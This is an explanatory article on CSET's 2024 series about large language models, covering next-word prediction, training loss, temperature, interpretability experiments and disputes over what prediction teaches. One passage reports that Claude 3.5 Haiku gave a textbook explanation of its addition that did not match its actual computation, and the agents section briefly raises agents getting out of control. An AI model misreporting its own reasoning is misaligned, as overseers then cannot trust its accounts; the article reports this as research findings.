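# "The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction": the CSET explainer series on large language models

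## The series, its intended readers and its reception

*Large Language Models Explained* is a series of three short articles about the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research organisation at Georgetown University that studies how new technologies affect security, published all three in March 2024. The first, *The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction*, argues that a model trained only to predict the next word picks up knowledge and skills that nobody taught it directly. The second, *How Developers Steer Language Model Outputs*, explains the further training that turns such a model into a usable product. The third, *Multimodality, Tool Use, and Autonomous Agents*, covers models that take in images and sound, operate other software and carry out tasks with little supervision.

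A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text. It produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token. Tokens are the words or pieces of words that the model processes and predicts. Its parameters are the numbers that training changes. Pre-training is the first and broadest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the next token of existing text. A base model has been through only pre-training. Fine-tuning is further training of a pre-trained model to change what it tends to produce.

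Helen Toner co-wrote all three articles, the first with Matthew Burtell and the other two with Thomas Woodside, according to the mid-March issue of CSET's newsletter *Worth Knowing* that year. She was then CSET's Director of Strategy and Foundational Research Grants, and had earlier served unpaid on OpenAI's non-profit board. She was still CSET's interim Executive Director in April 2026, and CSET now lists her as Executive Director. Burtell and Woodside were junior fellows on the grants team. According to CSET, Burtell had administered networks on a US Navy ship before earning a degree in computer science and mathematics at Yale, and Woodside, who also studied computer science at Yale, had worked on the safety and security of machine learning at Berkeley and the Center for AI Safety. Toner's degrees are in chemical engineering and security studies, so the technical training came mostly from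 the junior authors.

### A summary that is half true

By 2024 many people had heard that a chatbot just predicts the next word. The authors wanted to correct that summary without rejecting it. CSET repeated it in its notices for the second and third articles, adding both times that it "isn't the full story". In the second article, Woodside and Toner call it "an incomplete description" of most LLMs then in use.

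The summary is misleading because it makes prediction sound trivial, although predicting text well may require a model to learn a good deal about what the text describes. It also omits what developers do after pre-training, when they train the model further and connect it to other software. Woodside and Toner illustrate the effect of further training with GPT-3, an OpenAI model from before ChatGPT. Asked for the capital of France, the base version might respond "(2 points)", because the question resembles a line from an exam paper. ChatGPT usually answers the same question because it has been fine-tuned.

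Woodside and Toner write for "policymakers and the public". They explain training methods because hundreds of millions of people were already using products that depend on fine-tuning, while experts had only a limited understanding of how the different methods affect a model or where they fail. The distinction between initial training and fine-tuning also matters for rule-making, though Woodside and Toner don't explain how. For example, an official who thinks a chatbot just repeats what is on the internet will look to the training data for the cause of any objectionable output, and may never ask about the later stage, when the developer decided what the chatbot should refuse.

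### CSET's earlier attempts

CSET had already published several explainers on LLMs in 2023, which described them as predicting the next word, a description the series set out to amend. James Dunham, a CSET engineer who specialises in language software, wrote a one-page question-and-answer piece because CSET was receiving so many queries after ChatGPT's release. He wrote that ChatGPT basically takes the user's words and predicts what is likely to come next. He spent only a few sentences on how OpenAI had also trained it on example conversations and had people grade its responses. Toner wrote a companion piece on the terms "generative AI", "large language model" and "foundation model", which people were using interchangeably. She concluded that no clear technical boundaries separate them, and advised anyone who needs a precise definition, such as someone drafting legislation, to spell out what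 the chosen term covers.

Toner's May 2023 essay for TIME was more ambitious. It opens with Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist who could find nobody to explain why Microsoft's Bing chatbot had tried to break up his marriage. Toner blamed this kind of confusion partly on the comparisons people use for chatbots. Some people treat a chatbot as a person, as did a Google engineer who in 2022 sought legal representation for a language model he believed was sentient. Researchers reply that it is "autocomplete on steroids" or a "stochastic parrot", a machine that reshuffles human writing. Toner thought the researchers' comparisons were a useful corrective but did little to explain how such a machine can debug code or compose a sonnet.

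She proposed "improv machine" instead. Like an actor in an improvised scene, a chatbot looks for a fitting way to continue what has happened so far. If it says it wants to be free, it does so because the line suits the scene, which reveals nothing about any feelings, and asking it to drop the act only produces another act. The comparison also helps explain why chatbots invent facts. An actor who suddenly had to recite a stranger's biography would use whatever true details came to mind and make up the rest, much as a chatbot does when it cites a non-existent study by a real scholar. Toner concluded that chatbots are fine for output that stands on its own, such as a joke, or that the user can easily check, such as a form letter, but risky for answers that must be correct and that the user cannot check.

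Toner also noted that developers were training models with more data and computing power and finding new ways to shape what models produce. She wrote that either development might change chatbots so much that the improv comparison would no longer help explain them. These two developments are roughly the subject of the 2024 series. The improv comparison appears in only one passage of the first article, and Woodside and Toner don't use it in the other two.

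The nearest predecessor is *Controlling Large Language Model Outputs* (Ji, Goldstein and Lohn, December 2023), a longer primer that sorts the ways of controlling a model into four groups: editing the text used for pre-training, fine-tuning on chosen examples, fine-tuning guided by human ratings or written principles, and filtering the finished system's inputs and outputs. Ji, Goldstein and Lohn judged all of these "more like sledgehammers than scalpels". They also addressed a misconception close to the one above, that developers can easily steer a model by editing its training data. Woodside and Toner cover the two kinds of fine-tuning at greater length and refer readers to the primer for the filters.

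The series is more careful than the primer about whether language models understand anything. In the primer, Ji and colleagues describe the models as "complex probability-calculating machines" with no underlying understanding of what is factual or true. Three months later, in the series' first article, Burtell and Toner wrote that experts "disagree fiercely" about whether models understand anything. The two accounts are compatible, since a model might represent a great deal about the world and still have no dependable way to check its own statements. But a reader of the primer could easily think the broader question of understanding was settled.

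### How the articles are written

Burtell and Toner explain next word prediction through three examples, without mathematics. The first is a nursery rhyme, "Mary had a little", which both a person and a language model will complete with "lamb". In the second, the model completes a sentence about the actress who played Rose in *Titanic* with her name. In the third, it follows a sentence announcing a Python function to convert Celsius to Fahrenheit with working code. They compare the model to an improv partner who keeps the scene going by writing the correct code. The examples show readers that the same operation, which sounds trivial at first, can produce something a programmer could use.

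Most of the technical detail is in footnotes. One explains the loss, which measures how wrong a prediction was. Another explains temperature, a setting that controls how often a model chooses a word other than the most likely one. The first article links to outside reading on the Transformer, the network design behind essentially all LLMs at the time, and the third mentions it in a footnote. A reader learns how training works in outline (the model predicts a word, compares its prediction with the real text, and adjusts) but little about how the network produces the prediction. That seems enough for someone preparing for a committee hearing, but anyone who wants to judge whether the first article's argument is sound will need more.

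The articles are careful to identify unsettled questions. Burtell and Toner avoid the dispute over "understanding" by relying on a claim they call uncontroversial, that models learn statistical representations of their data, meaning ways of encoding features of the input as numbers that are useful for a task. They call it "hotly debated" whether success on unfamiliar problems is evidence of true reasoning. In the third article, Woodside and Toner say that experts disagree about whether Transformer-based systems can ever make commercially viable autonomous agents, and that nobody knows when, or if, the more ambitious kinds will arrive. The articles report these disagreements honestly, but they are hard to use because they mostly leave out each side's arguments.

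### The questions left for policymakers

The third article ends with questions rather than recommendations. The questions are about AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step goals with little human direction. These agents need scaffolding, ordinary software that turns the model's text into actions and feeds the results back to it. Woodside and Toner present the questions as examples and don't answer them.

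Woodside and Toner ask how the law should divide liability when an agent malfunctions and causes harm, since the fault might lie with the company that trained the model, whoever wrote the scaffolding, or the user who set the task. They also ask whether an agent should have to identify itself to the people it deals with, and whether governments, companies and civil society should build ways to track and respond to problems that agents cause when acting on their own.

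The question about tools is whether LLMs should be allowed to control sensitive financial, biological or chemical systems on their own, and whether keeping a "human in the loop" is a sufficient safeguard. Earlier in the article, Woodside and Toner give the example of an agent that has to log into an account to make a payment. Either the user steps in at that moment or the agent already has the password. They report that developers had begun to think about which actions should require a person but had no settled answer. The list also covers the additional ways attackers can exploit agents and image-reading models, the use of AI systems to oversee other AI systems, and dangers that might arise from agents interacting with one another or getting out of control.

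Woodside and Toner concede that most of this concerned systems still in development. They argue for starting early because the field had moved so fast, and GPT-3 had been a niche interest until about a year before they wrote. Later events have supported that argument. In 2026 CSET publicised a Fortune op-ed, with Toner's involvement, about an AI-driven cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the gap in AI policy that the attack exposed.

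### Reception

The best evidence that people read the series is in CSET's own *2024 Annual Report* (2025). Dewey Murdick, then CSET's director, named the organisation's four most widely read pieces of research that year, out of more than 80 pieces of analysis. He wrote that one "examined how large language models work", with a link to the first article. The others concerned the US military's use of AI, Chinese views on AI in warfare, and Huawei's chips. Murdick gave no reader numbers and linked only to the first article, so it is unclear how many people went on to the second and third, which contain most of the correction to "predicts the next word". Wide readership also doesn't show that the series changed any reader's views or any policy.

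References to the series outside CSET are few and scattered. There appears to be no published review or critique of it, although researchers have argued at length over the ideas behind its claims. The Digital Government Hub, an online library of resources for people who work in government, lists Toner's piece on terminology and the December 2023 primer on its CSET page, but not the 2024 series. That omission means little, because the page also omits Dunham's explainer, which the library does hold.

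CSET kept working on the same subjects. In April 2024 it published an explainer on "emergent" abilities, which are said to appear suddenly as models grow. In October it published *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World* (Toner, Bansemer and colleagues, 2024), a report on AI agents from a workshop that Toner, Burtell and Woodside had helped to organise. The explainer series had ended with a list of questions about agents.

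## The case that predicting words produces broad ability

In the first article of CSET's series, Burtell and Toner argue that completing a text can amount to answering a question or doing a task, and that a model learning to complete text well picks up much of the knowledge such tasks need. An example is enough to establish the first claim, but the second is harder to establish and depends on how training works.

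### Answering by completing

The *Titanic* prompt stops just before the actress's name. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, the software picks one of the most likely, and Kate Winslet's name appears. The user gets an answer without asking a question because the most likely way to finish a factual statement is often the true one.

Completing the Python prompt is harder than finishing the nursery rhyme, but the model uses the same procedure. It has to write the whole Celsius-to-Fahrenheit function over many tokens, adding each one to the text and predicting again from the longer version. For the code to work, the formula has to be right (multiply by 1.8 and add 32), and later lines have to use the names chosen in earlier ones.

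Burtell and Toner produced both examples with text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had already fine-tuned to follow instructions, so the screenshots can't show how much of the result came from pre-training. The examples do show that questions and tasks can be written as text for a model to complete.

### Guess, check, update

Pre-training starts with a model whose parameters are random numbers, so its first predictions are useless. Burtell and Toner illustrate the process with "Mary had a little lamb". The model receives only "Mary" and assigns a probability to each possible next word. The training program compares this prediction with the actual next word, "had", and adjusts the parameters to make "had" more likely after "Mary". The model then receives "Mary had", predicts the next word, and continues through the text in the same way.

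Researchers call this self-supervised learning. Supervised learning requires people to label examples first, for instance by marking which X-rays show a tumour. Ordinary text needs no labels because each prediction can be checked against the next word in the text, so developers can train on almost any text they can collect. Oh and Linzen (2026) write in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* that Meta trained Llama 3 on as many as 15 trillion words, while a typical English-speaking child has encountered at most 100 million by the age of 12.

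The check produces a number, the loss. For a single prediction,

loss = −ln p

where p is the probability the model gave to the token that really came next, and ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose the model gave "had" a probability of 0.2. The loss is 1.61. If an adjustment raises that probability to 0.5, the loss falls to 0.69. Complete confidence in the right token would bring it to zero. A probability of 0.01 gives 4.61, so a model pays heavily for nearly ruling out what then happens.

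Researchers score a model on a whole text by averaging the loss over all the tokens, and they call this average the cross-entropy loss or log-perplexity (Raschka, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, 2026). A model that predicts a text well can also compress it well. According to *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026), the loss on a token, with logarithms to base 2, is the minimum number of bits needed to store that token for someone who has the same model. A token with a probability of 0.2 takes 2.3 bits, and one with a probability of 0.5 takes one bit.

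The update relies on a method called backpropagation. The model computes each prediction through a long chain of calculations using its parameters, so a small change to any parameter usually changes the loss a little. Backpropagation works backward through the chain from the loss to find whether slightly increasing each parameter would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. The training program then moves each parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Each step improves the model very little, so training takes many steps.

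Burtell and Toner describe training one word and one update at a time, a simplification that doesn't affect the argument. A Transformer makes all four predictions in "Mary had a little lamb" in a single pass, each from only the words before it, and the program combines the losses from many texts before it changes any parameter. Burtell and Toner's main example is an OpenAI study, *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever, 2017), which used 128 stretches of 256 characters for each update. That makes 32,768 predictions per update, and the training ran for a million updates. Combining so many predictions keeps the quirks of any one sentence from having much effect on the parameters.

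### From words to numbers and back

A neural network can only do arithmetic, so each token must first become a list of numbers, called its embedding. These numbers also start out random, and training adjusts them along with the other parameters. The list can be treated as the coordinates of a point in space, and tokens with similar meanings tend to end up near each other. In Burtell and Toner's example, "raccoon" lies closer to "rabbit" than to "table" or "justice". Learning to predict words brings the two animals together because most words that could follow "the rabbit ran into the" could also follow "the raccoon ran into the", so similar numbers lead to good predictions for both.

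Directions in the embedding space can carry meaning too. The step from "Italy" to "Rome" may resemble the step from "France" to "Paris". In a made-up example with two-number embeddings, Italy is at (1, 2) and Rome is at (4, 3), so the step between them is 3 across and 1 up. If France is at (2, 6), the same step leads to (5, 7), and Paris should be near there. Real embeddings have far more numbers and the match is only rough, but a model with such a direction has something more general than a list of separate facts about capitals.

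A token has the same embedding wherever it appears, so the network has to add context later. A Transformer does this through attention. Oh and Linzen write that, for each word, the network takes a weighted average of its representations of the words so far and builds a new representation from that. In "Mary had a little", the representation at "little" can take in information from "Mary", which helps make "lamb" more likely than "money". At the end, the network gives every token in its vocabulary a score.

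Temperature comes in when the software turns these scores into probabilities. The software divides each score by the temperature, raises e (about 2.718) to the result, and divides by the total so that the probabilities add up to 1. With three candidates scoring 2, 1 and 0, a temperature of 1 gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Halving the temperature doubles the scores before that step and favours the leader much more strongly:

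| Temperature | Candidate scoring 2 | Candidate scoring 1 | Candidate scoring 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

Low temperatures suit factual questions. Higher temperatures give more varied text, which helps because always choosing the top candidate tends to produce formulaic writing. But temperature adds no knowledge, since it never changes the order of the candidates. If the wrong actress has the highest score, lowering the temperature only makes the model choose her more often.

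### What a network learned from product reviews

Burtell and Toner use the 2017 OpenAI study to show that as a model gets better at predicting, it can also get better at sentiment analysis, which means judging whether a text is favourable or unfavourable.

Radford and colleagues trained a network to predict the next character in Amazon product reviews. They used over 82 million reviews from 1996 to 2014, about 38 billion characters in total. The network was recurrent, an older design. It read one character at a time and kept a running summary of the text in 4,096 numbers, called units. Training took about a month on four graphics processors.

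They then ran other texts through the trained network and gave the resulting 4,096 numbers to a simple classifier, which learned from labelled examples to separate positive from negative. On a standard test made of sentences from film reviews, the classifier got 91.8% right. The previous best, 90.2%, came from a combination of 30 models. According to OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), 232 labelled sentences were enough to match the earlier record, which had needed 6,920.

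The classifier relied on surprisingly few of the units, and Radford and colleagues found one that tracked sentiment almost by itself. A cut-off on that unit alone classified 92.30% of IMDB film reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for all 4,096 units and 94.09% for the best system of the time. When the researchers held the unit at a positive or negative value while the network wrote new reviews, the tone changed to match, although the negative reviews sometimes included a cheerful sentence. This is the paper's most telling result, because a unit that merely correlated with sentiment would not have changed what the network wrote, so the network must have been using it to predict.

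This is an example of transfer learning, in which training on one task helps with another. The network's representation of text served both to predict reviews and to judge their sentiment. Burtell and Toner infer that working out whether a review was favourable must have helped the network predict what came next. Radford and colleagues thought so too, but they called it an "open question" why the network had isolated sentiment so cleanly.

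Burtell and Toner describe the skill as a by-product that the researchers noticed afterwards, which makes it sound more accidental than it was. Radford and colleagues were looking for a representation of sentiment and chose product reviews for that reason, since they suspected that earlier systems had done poorly partly because they had learned from novels. They were surprised by how compact and easy to interpret the result was. The benefit was also smaller on text that differed from the product reviews. On Yelp reviews of local businesses, the network scored 95.22%, slightly below the 95.64% of a plain classifier built on common short phrases, and it did badly at judging how closely captions of images and videos were related. The network had learned what helped it predict product reviews, where much of the wording depends on sentiment. This one case therefore can't show that prediction would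 also teach a model arithmetic or history, and Burtell and Toner need a more general argument for that.

### The textbook argument

Burtell and Toner introduce the case with a puzzle about a pronoun. A trophy would not fit in a brown suitcase "because it was too big". Grammatically, "it" could mean either object, but a reader knows that an object must be smaller than its container, so "it" must be the trophy. If "big" is changed to "small", "it" must be the suitcase. Researchers call such sentences Winograd schemas and use them to test for common sense. The puzzle can easily be turned into a prediction task by adding "The object that was too big was the" to the text and checking which noun the model gives the higher probability. Earlier systems found this hard, but Burtell and Toner write that by 2024 LLMs could do it easily.

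Anyone predicting the next word in a maths textbook, or in an interview with a historian, would do better if they knew some maths or history. Training data includes many such texts, so knowledge of almost anything people write about can improve a model's predictions. In *Some intuitions about large language models*, an essay from his time as a researcher at OpenAI, Wei regards next-word prediction as an enormous number of tasks at once. To finish "3 + 8 + 4 =", a model needs arithmetic. To choose between "good" and "bad" after a viewer reports laughing through a whole film, it needs the same judgement that the review network learned.

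The argument combines two claims that need different support. The first, that knowledge lowers the loss, is hard to dispute. Suppose a textbook line reads "17 × 6 =" and the model treats the answer as one token. A model that can predict only that some three-digit number comes next can do no better than spread its probability evenly over 900 candidates, for a loss of about 6.8. A model that can multiply might give 102 a probability of 0.9, for a loss of about 0.1. Factual knowledge also lowers the loss, and there is evidence of this in real models. Oh and Linzen use the sentence "Elvis Presley was born in the city of", which is easy to finish for anyone who knows he was born in Tupelo and nearly impossible for anyone else. A study they cite compared models' predictions with the time people took to read each word. The models predicted names like this much better than the readers did, and the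 gap was wider for larger models.

The other claim, that training will find the knowledge, has not been proved. Backpropagation favours any change that lowers the loss on the training text. Memorising "17 × 6 = 102" lowers the loss on that line just as well as learning to multiply, and Oh and Linzen note that models can memorise some passages after only a handful of exposures. Averaging the loss over all the training text also works against rare skills. If most of the text is not about maths, better arithmetic barely lowers the average, while better guesses about commas and common words lower it a lot.

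There are still good reasons to expect general skills. A list of memorised sums is no help with a new one, and a model with a limited number of parameters can't store every sum it might meet, so at some point learning a method for adding becomes a more efficient way to lower the loss. Experiments are needed to show whether training gets that far. The sentiment unit is a clear case where it did. However, *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) describes a failure that it attributes to next-token training itself rather than to the Transformer's design. The textbook argument is best read as explaining why prediction can teach so much, without guaranteeing that it will teach any particular thing.

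### People are poor at next-word prediction

The argument also depends on next-word prediction being demanding enough to be worth learning from. For *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) paid 60 people to read text from the web and guess each next token, showing them the right one after each guess. The players were staff and advisers of the researchers' laboratory or members of a Facebook group. Over 18,530 guesses they were right 29% of the time. GPT-3 was right 56% of the time on the same data, and a model with 125 million parameters, less than a thousandth of GPT-3's size, beat every player. Practice helped little, as the seven people who made more than 500 guesses, which took roughly five hours, scored between 26% and 32%.

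Models are trained to give probabilities, though, so counting correct guesses doesn't quite test what they were trained to do. Asking a person for probabilities on some 50,000 tokens is impractical, so in a second experiment 54 people saw a passage with two candidates for the next token, one real and one from a small version of GPT-2. They rated their confidence about which was real on an 11-level scale from 1% to 99%. From 1,640 such comparisons, Shlegeris and colleagues estimated the loss people would have had on the real tokens, which was well above that of small language models.

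Both experiments probably understate how well people predict text. Tokens are awkward for people to guess, and the gap in the first experiment shrank considerably when Shlegeris and colleagues counted only tokens that were whole words. In the second, some players found the scoring hard to follow, and people are bad at putting exact numbers on their confidence. The finding that models outperform people is more reliable than the size of the gap, at least for models with a billion parameters or more.

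*The pitfalls of next-token prediction* adds that the models may predict better than people because they store more general knowledge. This is consistent with Burtell and Toner's argument that prediction rewards knowledge. A finding by Shlegeris and colleagues limits that argument more. People write much more coherently than GPT-2, even though models of that generation predict better than people do. A writer needs only one good continuation, but a predictor has to weigh all the plausible ones, so it will learn many details that don't affect the quality of the text. Some of what a model learns in lowering its loss is therefore of little use for anything else.

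### Loss and ability since 2022

If prediction is the source of broad ability, models should become more capable as their loss falls. Outsiders could hardly check this for leading commercial models until November 2026, when OpenAI published the loss of 13 base models, from GPT-3.5 onwards, on a sample of its own code. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, takes a strong version of Burtell and Toner's view in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), where he writes that most other techniques are only "harnessing" an intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data.

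*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits a trend to OpenAI's figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. By the formula above, the typical probability on the correct token rose by about 2% a year in the first period and about 17% a year in the second. Raschka found it fascinating how well the loss still tracked the performance users perceive.

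The match is far from perfect. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on his blog Don't Worry About the Vase, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from what it did after pre-training. Mowshowitz also notes that the sample of code was small, and that scores from different model families are hard to compare because the models divide text into tokens differently.

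In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to measure the progress that loss does not capture, using models whose parameters anyone can download. Among those trained to reason at length, scores on a broad index of capabilities rose over time even when the base model's loss stayed the same. They rose about 52% as fast as the scores of the best such models overall, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If that holds more widely, roughly half of recent progress has come from something other than better prediction in pre-training.

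## Disputes over what prediction can teach

People disagree about whether the useful representations that Burtell and Toner describe capture only which words tend to go together or track the things the words describe. They also disagree about whether training on prediction leaves models with weaknesses, whether a model trained to imitate people can ever outperform them, and whether anyone can tell in advance what a larger model will be able to do.

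### Autocomplete, or more than that

Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West teach the sceptical view in an online course about chatbots. In *Autocomplete in Overdrive*, they ask the reader to finish a sentence about a horse and a cow returning home. Most people say "barn", and so does ChatGPT. On their account, an LLM is a vastly more powerful version of the system that suggests words on a phone. Given a question, it guesses which words would have come next if the question had been in its training data. They conclude that LLMs have no fundamental sense of truth and falsehood and no bodily experience of the world, and they warn students against believing that LLMs can reason logically.

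This view explains why a chatbot invents a citation as fluently as it gives a real one, and it discourages people from mistaking the chatbot for a person. Bergstrom and West find it "absolutely amazing" that prediction alone can do so much. They also concede that a pure text predictor couldn't hold a conversation as well as chatbots do, and that some of the skill comes from a later stage of training in which people rate the answers.

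The weak step in the argument is inferring how a model works from the task it performs. "It predicts the next word" describes the network's output without specifying the calculation that produced it. To find out whether a model can multiply or has only memorised the answer to a multiplication problem, researchers have to test it on new problems or look inside it.

The 2017 review network, with its single unit for sentiment, gave an early view of what a model represents internally, and the board game Othello later provided a cleaner case. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small Transformer on lists of moves, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. They then trained a second network, called a probe, which could identify the position of the discs from the Transformer's internal numbers with few errors. Because a probe can pick up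 information that the model never uses, the researchers also altered those numbers to represent a different position. The Transformer's predictions shifted to moves that were legal on the altered board.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes a similar study of a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic replaced parts of the network with an approximate copy built from components, called features, that people can interpret more easily. They gave the model a first line about someone who saw a carrot and "had to grab it", and it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model had written any of the second line, whereas a system that chose each word only to suit the words before it would not look for a rhyme until the end of the line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the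 model wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they inserted "green", it wrote a line that led up to "green". The model still produced one token at a time, but the word it would end on influenced the words before it.

Experiments of this kind are strong evidence because the researchers changed the representation and the output changed with it. They rule out the crudest version of the autocomplete view, in which a model produces text using only associations between neighbouring words. They don't address Bergstrom and West's point about bodily experience, and they give little indication of how often a model works this way. Lindsey and colleagues reported that their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

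Another of their findings complicates both sides' arguments. To add 36 and 59, the model ran two calculations in parallel, one estimating the total and the other working out the last digit, so it did more than recall the answer. But when the researchers asked how it had got the answer, it generated the schoolbook explanation of carrying the one, which was plausible text but didn't match the calculation.

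Tests of behaviour give evidence of how far a skill extends, which studies of internals mostly can't. But a right answer doesn't reveal the method behind it, so even a spectacular success leaves room for argument. Two months after an OpenAI model solved a famous open problem in mathematics, Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) described the science of AI "reasoning" as far from settled. Part of this dispute is about what "reasoning" means. The claim that models learn *only* surface patterns is empirical, though, and the experiments above are strong evidence against it.

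### Errors that come from the training task

A model can have rich representations and still make odd mistakes. McCoy, Yao and colleagues, in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (2024), asked what mistakes to expect from a system that learned by predicting internet text. Autoregression is the technical name for predicting each item in a sequence from the ones before it. They reasoned that such a system would favour likely text even where likelihood is irrelevant, and they used a standard rule of probability to explain why:

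P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

The left side is the probability of an answer given the question. On the right, the first factor measures how well the answer fits the question, and the second how likely the answer is as text on its own. Only one decoding of a cipher fits, so the second factor wouldn't matter if the network's estimate of fit were perfect, but it never is. Suppose the network gives the correct decoding a fit of 0.9 and a wrong one 0.05, and the wrong sentence is a hundred times more likely as English. The products are then in the ratio of 0.9 to 5, so the wrong answer scores higher. GPT-4 made this type of error with a coded message which said that some names "were chanted for security reasons", decoding "chanted" as "changed".

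McCoy and colleagues tested five models on 11 tasks. The best-known result concerns rot-13, a cipher that shifts every letter 13 places along the alphabet. For likely answers, they used sentences from a news service. They swapped in improbable words to make a less likely set, then shuffled those words to make an unlikely set. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the likely sentences and 13% of the unlikely ones, although the decoding rule is the same for both.

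GPT-4 also did better on tasks that are more common online. People on internet forums use rot-13 to hide spoilers, while hardly anyone uses a shift of 12, which is no more complicated. GPT-4 was right at least half the time on the three most common shifts and less than 3% of the time on every other. Its wrong answers were sometimes famous quotations, such as "To be or not to be" for a coded sentence about a doctor of humanities.

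Another pair of tasks is relevant to CSET's own example. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 were reasonably good at multiplying a number by 9/5 and adding 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, but they did poorly when told to multiply by 7/5 and add 31. A model that converts temperatures correctly may therefore not have learned to apply formulas in general.

McCoy and colleagues argued that some tasks are harder for LLMs than others, without claiming that any are impossible. They found that asking GPT-4 to work step by step raised its accuracy but didn't eliminate the pattern. They also acknowledged that other kinds of statistical training would probably produce similar effects. The models they tested had also been fine-tuned, so the experiments can't isolate next-word prediction as the cause. Still, thinking about the training task led the researchers to failures that an exam written for people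 would probably have missed.

These models dated from 2023 and early 2024. A follow-up paper, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), tested a preview version of o1, which OpenAI had trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. On the cipher, o1 scored 92% for the most likely answers and 47% for the least likely. It did far better than GPT-4 on both, but like GPT-4 it still did worse when the answer was unlikely.

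The effect of task rarity on accuracy had mostly disappeared. o1 scored 100% when forming acronyms from the first letters of words, which is a common task, and 99.9% when using the second letters, which is rare. But it used many more tokens on the rare version before answering. When the researchers made some tasks harder, for instance by asking o1 to sort words that all began with "i", it again did better at alphabetical order than at the reverse. Some of the weakness remained, though o1 could make up for it on easy problems with extra work.

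Song, Han and Goodman (2026) surveyed the wider research in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* and found that significant failures persist even in seemingly simple situations. Their survey covers many kinds of failure, so it can't settle whether the strongest current models still favour likely answers. McCoy and colleagues' prediction is worth testing again on those models, since two more years of training could have greatly narrowed the gap.

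### Whether imitation stops at human level

Woodside and Toner state in the second article that supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on chosen examples, can teach it only to mimic human performance, never to exceed it. They add that if people often make errors at a task, the model will learn those errors. This reasoning looks sound, because a model trained to match human examples scores best by copying them exactly, mistakes included.

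But the examples usually come from many people, who make different mistakes. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of this in chess. They trained Transformers to predict the next move in online games, using only lists of moves, and set a maximum rating for the players in each model's training data. Two models, one with a maximum of 1000 and the other with a maximum of 1300, both played at about 1500.

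They managed this only at a low temperature, the setting that makes a model favour its top choice. For example, suppose the players in some position find the best move 40% of the time and otherwise choose evenly among four bad moves, at 15% each. A perfect imitator at a temperature of 1 also finds the best move 40% of the time, but at 0.5 it finds it 64% of the time, and near zero it almost always does. Lowering the temperature amounts to taking a vote among all the players in the data, which cancels out their individual mistakes.

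The other condition is that the players make different mistakes. If 60% of them make the same mistake, it wins the majority vote, and a model run at low temperature makes it every time. Zhang and colleagues found that a third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, didn't play better than those players, and they attributed this to a lack of diversity in the data.

Woodside and Toner's rule is therefore too strong as stated, at least if the chess result carries over from training a model from scratch to fine-tuning one. That seems likely because both kinds of training reward imitation. But the exception is limited, because a vote can't correct a misconception that most people share. Woodside and Toner mention that the base version of GPT-3 sometimes claimed that cracking one's knuckles can cause arthritis. If most of the relevant text repeats that belief, a lower temperature will only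 make the model repeat it more reliably. A vote also can't favor a brilliant move that almost none of the players would consider. A rating of 1500 is well within the range of ordinary amateurs, so the models outplayed the players whose games they learned from but didn't come near the best human players.

"Human level" is an imprecise standard. LLMs already beat people at next-word prediction, as Shlegeris and colleagues found, and a single model can draw on more subjects than any one writer knows. A model that learns by imitation can therefore exceed an individual in breadth and consistency. But for abilities beyond those of anyone in the data, Woodside and Toner look to reinforcement learning, which scores results instead of comparing them with human examples.

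### Foreseeing what a larger model can do

As developers add computing power, data and parameters to a model, its loss falls along a smooth curve that researchers can forecast fairly well. They call these regularities scaling laws. Particular abilities have been much less predictable, and Woodside's April 2024 explainer for CSET sets out the argument that followed.

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei and colleagues, most of them then at Google, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They added that nobody could predict such an ability by extending the trend from the smaller models. Three-digit addition became a common example, because models were bad at it up to a certain size and then their scores rose sharply. The worry for policymakers is that if skill at addition can appear without warning, so might skill at finding and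 exploiting flaws in critical software.

A year later researchers at Stanford replied with *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* They argued that the jumps came from the way researchers had scored the tests. An addition problem usually earns a mark only if every digit is right, so a model that gets most of the digits scores the same as one that gets none. Take 657 + 585, which has the four-digit answer 1,242. If a model gets each digit right with the same probability, independently of the others, its chance of getting the whole answer is that probability multiplied by itself four times:

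| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
| --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.06 |
| 0.7 | 0.24 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 |

The left column rises in equal steps, but in the right column the first step adds about 5 percentage points and the last about 42. The Stanford researchers scored the same kind of problem by how many digits a model would have to change to reach the right answer. Progress on that measure was smooth, and they could use it to predict the jump in the original score.

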